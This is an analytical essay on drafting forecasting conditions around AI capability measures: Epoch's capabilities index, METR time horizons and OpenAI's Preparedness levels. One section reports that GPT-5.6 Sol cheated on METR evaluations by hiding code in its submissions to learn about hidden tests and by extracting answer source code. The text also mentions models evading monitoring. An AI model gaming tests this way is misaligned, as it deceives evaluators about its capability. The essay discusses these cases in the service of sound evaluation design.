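Some score changes come from new scoring rules rather than new data. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's index scored each reasoning setting separately and gave GPT-5 mini 141.96 at medium effort. The July edition gives each model a single score, so GPT-5 mini gets 145.83 at both medium and high effort. A condition based on the July edition therefore can't specify a reasoning budget. The fitting method has also changed, from least squares in the paper to a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each score.

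Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the latest official scores at the end of the year if the index's method, scaling or set of benchmarks changes. If the scores "change their meaning", the resolver may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous. The rule does not define a change of meaning, so forecasters also have to guess how the resolver will use that discretion.

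### Freeze, compare or add a margin

A drafter can freeze the difficulty and slope of each benchmark. A resolver would then find the value of C that best fits a new model's scores, and no later data could change the scale. This is feasible because Epoch AI's code is public. Freezing the index itself would not work, because an edition published before the question opens has no scores for models added later.

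A frozen index becomes less precise as models approach the maximum scores on its benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the benchmark ARC-AGI a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a score of 98% implies an ECI of about 164 and a score of 99% implies about 167. That one-point difference corresponds to nearly three months of progress, and a frozen index never adds a harder benchmark that could measure the model's capability more precisely. Freezing works well over a year or less. For a 2029 deadline, it makes more sense to let the index develop and specify in advance which future edition will count, such as the first one published at least 90 days after the model's release.

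A question can also set the threshold relative to a named model's score in the same edition. Epoch AI itself compares a gap of 8 points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which readers can picture more easily than "158". But GPT-5 is fixed at 150, so "at least 11.5 points above GPT-5" is the same condition as "at least 161.5", and its answer changes between the July and September editions in the same way. Other baselines can make the condition less stable. GPT-5.5 Pro's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 grew from 3.0 to 4.0 points between those editions, more than twice the change in GPT-5.5 Pro's own score.

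A relative threshold is useful against rescaling. Epoch AI might one day move the anchors: Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes keeping them at 130 and 150 only as a "rough plan". A gap in points survives if every score shifts by the same amount, but not if the size of a point changes. A ratio survives both:

R = (ECI_model − ECI_GPT-5) / (ECI_GPT-5 − ECI_Sonnet)

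Adding a constant to every score cancels out in each bracket, and multiplying every score by a constant cancels out in the division, so R doesn't depend on the index's arbitrary scale. R can still change when the scores are re-estimated. GPT-5.5 Pro had R = 0.56 in July and 0.59 in September.

The drafter needs a margin to allow for re-estimation. In September, Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 Pro a 90% interval of 159.0 to 164.9, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. With that standard deviation, an estimate of 161.71 means a 55% chance that the model is really above 161.5, and July's estimate of 161.29 means a 45% chance. The evidence barely changed between the two estimates, but a threshold of 161.5 with no margin would change the answer from No to Yes. To be 90% sure that a model is above 161.5, the drafter would have to require an estimate of about 163.8. At 14 points a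 year, the extra 2.3 points delay the condition by roughly two months, which is short for a question that runs for more than two years.

These remedies deal with different problems, so a long-running question should use all of them. In the running example, the condition could read:

> If a general-purpose model released before 1 January 2029 is at least twice as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch AI's public general index, in the first edition published at least 90 days after the model's release, ...

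On the present scale this means a score of 190. If the September trend continued in a straight line, the best models would reach it around the middle of 2028. This threshold includes a margin for a drafter who has a score of about 187 in mind. The condition needs the word "public" because Anthropic has its own version of Epoch AI's index, which uses many internal benchmarks and produces scores that are not directly comparable with the published ones.

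### Capability is not one number

The equation assumes that a single C describes a model on every kind of task. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is untrue and made the assumption for simplicity. The equation still predicts scores better than one might expect, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

The exceptions differ by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted from its C and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic trains more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. They also cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second dimension behind the scores, called "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision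 and mathematics.

To check whether a general index is suitable, a drafter can imagine two models with the same index score, one good at code and poor with images, the other the reverse. If M should work equally well on both, the general index is fine. If M might fail on the first model because it can write code that evades monitoring, the condition should measure programming.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber security, all on the same scale as the general one. It gives the example of a model with a general score of 155 that does as well in mathematics as a typical model at 160. On a mathematics test with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.21, the general score predicts a result of 50% and the mathematics score predicts 74%. The gap can be larger for specialised systems, which may get a low general score despite being very capable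 in their own field. A model built for hacking could therefore fall below a general threshold even though it has the ability the question is about.

Narrower indices can be less reliable. A domain score needs only two benchmarks, so a fault in one matters far more than it would among 41. Narrow indices also usually have less data, and Costa cites simulation evidence that small or clustered samples of models make scales of this type unstable. None of the three covers the abilities that alignment researchers often worry about most, such as recognising when they are being tested or deceiving an overseer. For those, the drafter needs a direct test, even if that test will not stay useful for as long.

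The general index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. If Epoch AI adds five coding benchmarks and one image benchmark before 2029, a score of 190 will reflect coding ability more than it does now. The ratio R does not protect against this, because the scale stays the same and only the mix of benchmarks changes.

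### When every benchmark saturates

The index needs a continuing supply of harder benchmarks to stay useful as models saturate the current ones, even though Epoch AI launched it as "saturation-proof" and its scale has no maximum. If a model scores 99% on every benchmark, its estimated capability is far above all the benchmarks' difficulties, but the scores give almost no information about how far.

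In practice, a model that exceeds 90% on every test might get no score, because Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%. A condition of "at least 190" could therefore go unmet because the model scored too high to be included. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the hardest benchmarks were still well beyond the best models, though they suspected that the fit exaggerated how hard those benchmarks were.

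New benchmarks solve the problem only if they overlap in difficulty with the old ones. Suppose every older model scores zero on the new tests and every newer model scores 99% or more on the old tests. The new tests are clearly much harder, but the estimate of how much harder depends on tiny differences in scores near 0% and 100%. An error in that estimate shifts the index scores of all later models up or down together, including the score that is supposed to reach the threshold of 190. An index has to add harder tests while some models still get middling scores on both the old and the new tests.

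A drafter can't make Epoch AI do this, but can specify in the question what happens if it doesn't. The sensible fallback is to keep the condition open when a model goes unscored because its results are too high, and to resolve it once a later edition includes enough harder tests. The fallback needs a final date, after which a named panel decides whether the model is beyond X or the question is void. Without such a rule, the question could resolve as though no model had reached X, just when M most needed testing.

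## Task time horizons as conditions

A time horizon is easier to picture than a score on a combined index. It is measured in hours of skilled human work, so a drafter can choose a threshold by thinking about actual jobs. Unlike a benchmark score, which can't exceed 100%, it has no maximum. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's results for two models in 2026 show that the condition in the running example, "a model with a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours", is incomplete.

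### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR uses self-contained tasks that a program can score, drawn from software engineering, machine learning and cyber security. It pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's length. If nobody has completed a task while being timed, a researcher usually estimates its length.

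METR then runs the model on every task several times, usually six or eight, in a harness that gives it tools. Software and staff check for cheating, reviewers rescore the runs where cheating is found, and each run is scored as a pass or a fail. According to METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this typically takes at least one to two weeks per model.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. METR (2026), in a post about its modelling assumptions, gives the formula as

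P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where t is the task's length for a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the same one as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. If t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. The horizon at any other success rate p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 80%, this becomes h × (1/4)^(1/β). On METR's first suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.58. With a slope of 1.5, the same 50% horizon would imply an 80% horizon of 1 hour 55 minutes. A condition of "a five-hour time horizon" with no success rate is therefore ambiguous by a factor of about ten for a model like Opus 4.5.

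A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may be much more or less likely than that to succeed on a particular two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the test of method M uses only a few long tasks, the drafter should check whether the model can do them at all, because it may behave differently on a task it can't complete.

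A horizon also doesn't measure how long a model works on its own. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. A long horizon is therefore weaker evidence that a model will take several hundred steps, at any of which it might lapse. A drafter concerned about such lapses should set a minimum number of steps in the outcome test as well as a horizon in the condition.

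### A five-hour condition

Suppose a question had opened in December 2025 with the condition "METR reports a 50% time horizon of at least five hours". Opus 4.5, then the leading model on this measure, would have missed the threshold by 11 minutes. In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and moved the tests to different software. On the new version, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes.

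METR changed the figures again on 3 March 2026. Its fitting procedure had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR's post on the correction shows the new horizon for Opus 4.5 only on a chart, so someone resolving the question would have to look it up in METR's data. Any cut of more than 6.25% would put Opus 4.5 back below five hours.

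| Measurement of Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% horizon | At least five hours? |
|---|---|---|
| First suite, old test software | 4 h 49 min | No |
| First suite, new test software | 4 h 30 min | No |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | 5 h 20 min | Yes |
| Time Horizon 1.1 after a cut of 0–20% | 4 h 16 min to 5 h 20 min | Depends on the exact cut |

These changes should hardly affect what a reader believes about the model. With a slope of 0.58, the predicted success rate on five-hour tasks is 49.5% for a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and 50.9% for a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, so a difference of 1.4 percentage points changes the condition from No to Yes.

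The estimates for other models changed more. GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes on the first suite to 3 hours 34 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1, so a three-hour condition would also have changed from No to Yes. The horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, but considers the larger suite an improvement worth that change.

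Adding a margin to the threshold would help account for measurement error. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 on Time Horizon 1.1 ran from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. If the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, a drafter who wants to be 90% sure that a model's true horizon exceeds five hours would need to require an estimate of about eight hours. If horizons double every four months, the higher threshold would be met a little under three months later.

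### Too few long tasks

METR has to include tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, because only the failures put an upper limit on the model's time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR could then say that the model was better than its predecessors but not by how much, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

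The estimate also depends on choices in the analysis. METR's post on modelling assumptions tried several alternatives for Opus 4.6:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Published method after the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| All runs on tasks under 15 minutes scored as passes | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks that METR keeps private | 7 h 11 min |

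A ten-hour condition would resolve Yes under the first analysis and No under the other three. METR notes that reasonable alternative methods generally give estimates within its wide confidence intervals, and it considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of method.

In the second row, the model does better on very short tasks but gets a lower 50% horizon. The curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted slope shallower, which stretches the curve to the right and raises the 50% horizon. If the failures disappear, the slope steepens and the 50% horizon falls, while the 80% horizon nearly doubles to over two hours. A new model that makes fewer careless mistakes could therefore miss a condition on the 50% horizon that a less reliable model would have met.

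The third row reflects how uncertain the task lengths are. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times from humans. METR is most likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest, which raises the horizons of the strongest models. The size of the adjustment is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out that it should be zero.

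The drop in the last row comes mostly from the suite's five public research-engineering tasks from the RE-Bench benchmark. Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on four of them, and a handful of tasks can move the estimate by hours. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the suite's public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate.

For example, in a simplified case where a suite has only five tasks of about 20 hours and the slope is 0.6, a model that completes two of them has a success rate of 40% at that length, and the formula gives a horizon of 10 hours. Completing a third task raises the success rate to 60% and the horizon to 39 hours. METR's fit also uses the shorter tasks, which reduces this difference, but those tasks provide little information about where success drops below 50% for a model that passes most of them.

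### A 16-hour condition

METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026, with a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours". Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the 95% interval as 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite.

Whether Mythos Preview meets a 16-hour condition depends on small differences in wording. It literally meets "METR reports a horizon of at least 16 hours." Whether it meets "more than 16 hours" is unsettled, because the reported figure is consistent with exactly 16. If the condition requires the whole 95% interval to lie above 16 hours, Mythos Preview does not meet it. If the condition excludes results that METR calls unreliable, whoever resolves the question has to decide whether METR's notice about measurements above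 16 hours covers a result of "at least 16 hours."

The interval also can't show whether the true horizon exceeds the threshold, because both 10 hours and 50 hours are compatible with the data. A drafter could ask for the probability that it does, but METR doesn't publish one, and a resolver would have to assume an error distribution to calculate it. It is simpler to use the point estimate and to say in advance that a published lower bound counts as an estimate equal to that bound.

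Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem. METR (2026) tested the model in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated on its ReAct harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

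The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that Sol's 50% horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treats attempts in which the model cheated. The low figure presumably comes from counting cheating as failure and the high one from counting it as success. METR doesn't consider any of these values a reliable measure of what the model can do. A 16-hour condition with no rule on cheating could resolve either way, and a question writer who had never heard of Sol would have had little reason to include such a rule.

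METR also notes that the prompts in its harness can affect how often a model cheats. If cheating counts as failure, the result therefore depends partly on how clearly the prompt forbids cheating. Counting it as failure is still better for most capability conditions, because a run in which the model copied the answer is no evidence that it could have done the work.

### How prediction markets dealt with this

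Several Manifold markets are about METR's horizons, and their rules address some of these problems. *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?* covers models released by 28 February and uses METR's figures as they stood on 30 April. If METR reports several horizons, the market uses the one from the most comprehensive set of tasks. If METR publishes only separate results for different subsets, the creator may void the market by resolving it "N/A".

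By these rules the answer should be "8 to 16 hours", which traders at one point gave a 13% chance. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then corrected it in March to 11 hours 59 minutes. Both figures fall in the same range, so the correction didn't change the answer. If they had fallen in different ranges, the fixed reading date would have determined which one to use.

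Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* has narrower ranges, including 8 to 12 hours and 12 to 16 hours. The same correction would have moved Opus 4.6 across the 12-hour boundary by one minute. By the summer, Mythos Preview had overtaken Opus 4.6, but its result of "at least 16 hours" could fall in either of the market's top two ranges, 16 to 24 hours and 24 hours or more. The market uses METR's "headline" result and may resolve N/A if METR stops publishing one and its later tests are too different to compare, but that clause doesn't cover a headline result with no upper end.

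Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* has a series of thresholds, such as more than 12 and more than 16 hours, and each can resolve Yes as soon as a model passes it. Between 20 February, when METR added Opus 4.6, and the correction on 3 March, the creator could have resolved "more than 12 hours" as Yes based on a figure that METR then withdrew. The market has no rule for corrections or cheating. If any figure that METR calculates counts as "measured by METR", the highest figure for Sol passes every threshold up to the last, 50 hours.

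The most detailed rules are in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, which copies a question from a survey by AI Digest. A new suite replaces the current one if it is "a clear successor with comparable difficulty" for tasks of the same length. Results don't count if a program grades several attempts and keeps the best, and scores inflated by contaminated training data are adjusted or disqualified. One person, Eli Lifland, makes the final decision.

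Time Horizon 1.1 shows how much that person may have to decide. It was clearly METR's successor to the first suite, but GPT-5's horizon rose by half and GPT-4's fell by half, which suggests that the two suites' tasks were not comparably difficult at every length. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the first suite and 89 on the new one. The first figure falls in this market's "3.5 to 4 months" range and the second in "less than 3 months".

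METR's own staff doubted that such questions would have clear answers. In an informal poll in late 2025, they gave an average chance of 68% that the best 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours, assuming METR still reported something like its current measure. They gave an average chance of only about 60% that the question would resolve unambiguously. The poll, which a trader copied into the discussion of two of the markets, had 10 to 12 respondents, about half of them technical researchers, and its author called it very rough.

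For a 16-hour time horizon, the right forecast from the poll is 68% if a missing measurement voids the question, and 0.6 × 0.68, or about 41%, if it counts as No. Two drafters with the same view of AI progress could therefore get forecasts 27 percentage points apart because only one wrote an N/A clause.

### A new suite and missing models

METR had already described its Time Horizon 1.1 suite as nearly saturated in its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February. On 20 November 2026, it published new results by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

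The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some of the new tasks test judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

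Longer tasks can put an upper limit on horizons that were too long for the old suite to bound. But a condition that uses only the phrase "METR's 50% time horizon" may now refer to a different mix of skills. In METR's original paper, AI agents did worse on messier tasks, so a horizon that includes open-ended work could be shorter than one for software alone, even for the same model. A drafter who names Time Horizon 1.1 avoids that change, but METR may stop running the old suite on new models.

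Some strong models never get a time horizon. METR warns that its tracker is not a complete record of the most capable models. In the summer of 2026, the tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a figure. METR has limited staff and tends to prioritize evaluations that inform assessments of AI risk. For its September test of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access for ten business days and used five separate tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Results on five tasks can show that a model is strong at research engineering, but they don't provide a time horizon to check against a condition.

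This matters more for an alignment question than for a market on the state of the art, which can use the best figure available. The running example needs a particular model on which to test M. If the first model past the threshold has no measured time horizon, M will be tested on a later model or not at all.

### Software tasks and real work

A time horizon measured on METR's task suite describes performance on tasks like those in the suite. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, such as self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential growth but different absolute horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

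Time horizons can differ widely between task suites, even within machine learning. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies a similar method to a different set of machine-learning tasks and gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 37.7 hours, about three times METR's figure, and GPT-5 a horizon of 14.5 hours, about four times METR's. The condition "a 50% time horizon of at least 30 hours" therefore needs to name the suite.

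Data from OpenAI and Google on how often their models complete real research tasks suggest much shorter horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these data to estimate an 80% success horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or unsolvable requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

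Part of that gap comes from how the comparison was made. Naam derives the METR-style figures from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, since METR hadn't measured those models. METR also times people who are new to a task, and an expert who knows the project may finish up to ten times faster, so the same work counts as longer on METR's scale. Even after adjusting for a tenfold difference, a gap of three or four times would remain. Real tasks also often lack the clear success criteria that METR's tasks have.

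If the concern is that M might fail when a model does open-ended research inside a company, a condition based on a METR time horizon would be met too early. It would include models that complete long, well-specified programming tasks but still need frequent help with real projects. M might work on those models but fail on the ones the drafter had in mind. METR's tasks are a good match if the concern is autonomous coding in a closed environment.

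### Thresholds for a 2029 deadline

METR found earlier that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months from 2024. Suppose the best 50% horizon was 16 hours in May 2026. It would pass 40 hours around October 2026 if it doubled every four months, and around February 2027 if it doubled every seven. If a question asks whether models will reach 40 hours by January 2029, the answer therefore depends mostly on whether METR will measure a horizon that long.

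By January 2029, the same two rates would give horizons of about 4,100 hours (about two years of full-time work) and 380 hours (more than nine weeks). A threshold would have to lie between these figures for it to be uncertain whether AI capabilities will reach it by then. METR would also need tasks of that length, and either people to time on them or credible estimates of how long people would take.

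Horizons that long may be a poor measure of ability. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that people can rarely split a one-hour debugging task into parts but can usually split a month of software work. If agents can do the parts reliably and keep good records, a model that handles 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. Its measured horizon could then rise sharply without a matching gain in ability. Cotra doubts that splitting up the work will fully succeed, because large projects still benefit from people who understand the whole, but she thinks it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

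A horizon condition works better with a shorter deadline. It can also use the 80% horizon, which stays within the range of METR's tasks for longer. On the chart Naam reproduces, Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, and METR's suite has many more tasks of that length than of 16 hours. A success rate of 80% is also closer to the level at which somebody might leave a model to work alone. But the 80% horizon depends more on the shape of the fitted curve. METR found that reasonable alternative fits raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% but lower their 50% horizons by up to 35%.

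A condition for a question that runs to the start of 2028 could read:

> If, before 1 January 2028, METR publishes an 80% time horizon of at least 32 hours for a general-purpose model, using the task suite it uses for its headline figures at the time and counting every run in which cheating is detected as a failure, ... A published lower bound counts as an estimate of that value, and confidence intervals do not affect the result.

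A time horizon of 4 hours in May 2026 would reach 32 hours after three doublings, in May 2027 at the faster rate or February 2028 at the slower one. The condition is therefore uncertain because of the pace of progress as well as METR's plans. It still needs a fallback rule in case METR doesn't test a strong model.

The rule on cheating affects the measured horizon when M itself reduces cheating. Testing M requires training a second model from the same base with M, and that model will be less inclined to exploit a faulty test. If cheating counted as success, M could push the second model's horizon below 32 hours with no loss of ability. If cheating counts as failure, M may raise the horizon, because the model attempts the tasks honestly and completes some of them. The drafter should therefore apply the threshold only to the model without M, and check separately that M has not made the second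 model much less capable.

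## Levels declared by developers as conditions

OpenAI checks every frontier model it plans to release against its own safety framework, even if METR never measures the model's time horizon. A condition based on the level a developer declares is quick to resolve, because the developer usually announces it. Such a condition can also cover dangerous abilities, such as breaking into secure systems, that general benchmarks measure only indirectly. But "reaches the level" can mean several things, and the definition used can change whether and when the condition is met.

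### What the levels mean and who assigns them

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels in each of three categories. A "High" model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of threat with no precedent. In shortened form, the definitions are:

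| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic technical training create known threats | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or produces a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of practical security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal |
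| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research and development |

OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance what score on each would indicate that a model may have reached a level. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the results and can ask for more evidence, such as expert assessments or laboratory studies. It then judges all the evidence together, so no single score determines the level. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

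OpenAI publishes the results for major deployments, usually in a system card (a safety report that accompanies a model). It may redact them. It does not commit to publishing results for models it never deploys, so GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September, could have passed a threshold without any published report.

The drafter also has to choose the category that fits the suspected cause of failure. A model's ability to help a novice make a known toxin has little to do with whether method M works on an email agent. Cyber ability is more relevant, since a model that can break into secure systems may also be able to disable its monitoring. Self-improvement is relevant if the worry is that AI systems will change faster than researchers can test M. One sign that a model has reached the Critical level for self-improvement is that, for several months, a generation's worth of progress takes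 a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI could confirm that sign only months after the ability appeared.

Other developers use different levels. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind calls its own "critical capability levels". Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold, as worded in 2025, required a model that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, while OpenAI's High level for self-improvement requires only a very good assistant. Quite different models would therefore satisfy a condition such as "any leading developer declares a dangerous level of AI research ability".

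### Four claims about one model

The condition "a model reaches OpenAI's High level" could refer to any of four claims:

- the model has the capability;
- OpenAI cannot rule out that it has the capability;
- OpenAI treats the model as if it had the capability;
- OpenAI applies the safeguards that go with the level.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on the web, in July 2025. The company decided to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It later treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in the same category.

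In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI again had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* had stated that the earlier GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach High.

Fortune (2026) quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", a less careful description than the one in the system card. A question on whether an OpenAI model would reach High could have resolved Yes based on Altman's post and No based on the system card for the same launch.

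A developer can sensibly treat a model as dangerous while believing it probably isn't. If safeguards cost K and would prevent a loss of L from a model with the dangerous capability, they are worth applying whenever the probability that the model has it is above K/L. If the loss is 20 times the cost, they are worth applying at any probability above 5%. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the rating of ChatGPT agent as this kind of precaution.

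The precaution greatly affects the forecast. In the earlier example, M has a 30% chance of working where the capability is present and an 80% chance where it is absent. If only 10% of the models that OpenAI treats as High have the capability, the forecast is 75%. If 90% of the models that OpenAI states have reached High have it, the forecast is 35%.

The safeguards clause is the hardest of the four to resolve, because people can disagree about which safeguards a level requires. According to Fortune (2026), safety experts claimed that OpenAI had not applied the required protections against misalignment to GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that these protections are necessary only if high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to operate independently for extended periods), and that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy.

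The framework partly supports both sides. OpenAI uses the phrase "in conjunction with" when describing the risk, but the list of safeguards next to it calls for protection against misalignment in any large-scale internal use of a High cyber model and doesn't mention autonomy. Anyone resolving a question on whether OpenAI "applies the matching safeguards" would have to settle this dispute first.

The required safeguards can also change while the capability stays the same. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust them if a competitor releases an equally capable model without comparable protection, subject to conditions that include a public acknowledgement. The 2025 framework has no standard for the Critical level and commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified one.

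### How wording changed the date for GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. It said it had reached this conclusion "last night", which would be 6 August, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) later gave the date as 7 August. OpenAI immediately tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. On 18 August, a significant number of these workloads were still paused, and OpenAI still said only that Astra "may" have the capability.

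The designation came on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced: "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". Two days later OpenAI began releasing the model and published OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes it as the company's first to reach Critical in cybersecurity. The date on which Astra met a condition depends on the wording:

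| Condition | Date met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out Critical | 6 or 7 August |
| OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical | 7 August |
| OpenAI applies stricter safeguards because Astra may be Critical | From 7 August, with some work still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI states that Astra meets Critical | 1 September |
| OpenAI releases a model that it has designated Critical | 3 September |
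| Astra has the capability | Unknown |

A question with a deadline of 31 August would have resolved Yes if it was based on "cannot rule out" and No if it was based on "meets".

OpenAI used the weeks in between to gather evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. So it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account.

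The earlier trigger gives a drafter a few weeks to prepare the test of M. But the evidence could have led OpenAI to judge the model below Critical after the condition had already selected it.

News reports are a poor basis for resolving these questions. In August, eWeek's headline *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* treated the level as reached before OpenAI had assigned it to any model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) correctly explained that the assessment was preliminary, but it listed harmful persuasion among the framework's risk areas, although OpenAI had removed that category in April 2025.

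For the running example, a condition on a declared level could read:

> If OpenAI states on its website before 1 January 2029 that one of its models has reached the Critical level for AI self-improvement, ... The condition is met on the date OpenAI publishes the statement. A statement that OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has reached the level, or is treating a model as if it had, does not count.

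The condition uses self-improvement because Astra has already met the Critical level for cybersecurity. A drafter who needs the cybersecurity level could ask about the first model to receive that designation after the question opens, but another may soon follow Astra.

### When a developer rewrites its framework

OpenAI has already changed its levels once. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The 2025 version kept only High and Critical. It also dropped persuasion as a category and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of areas for further research, which have no levels. Nobody could now resolve a question on whether OpenAI will rate a new model Medium for persuasion.

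OpenAI also changed what "Critical" means. A forecasting question proposed in early 2025 supposes that, by the end of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind has developed a model that would, "if tested", meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It then asks for the chance that at least one company with such a model will break a material safety commitment by the end of 2027. The question relies on the older definition, under which a model could be Critical in any of three ways:

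| Ability that made a model Critical in the older definition | Level in the April 2025 framework |
|---|---|
| Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat | Critical |
| Enables anyone to create a known threat | Roughly High, for people with a basic technical background |
| Completes the whole production of a regulated or new threat without human intervention | Critical, but only for biological threats |

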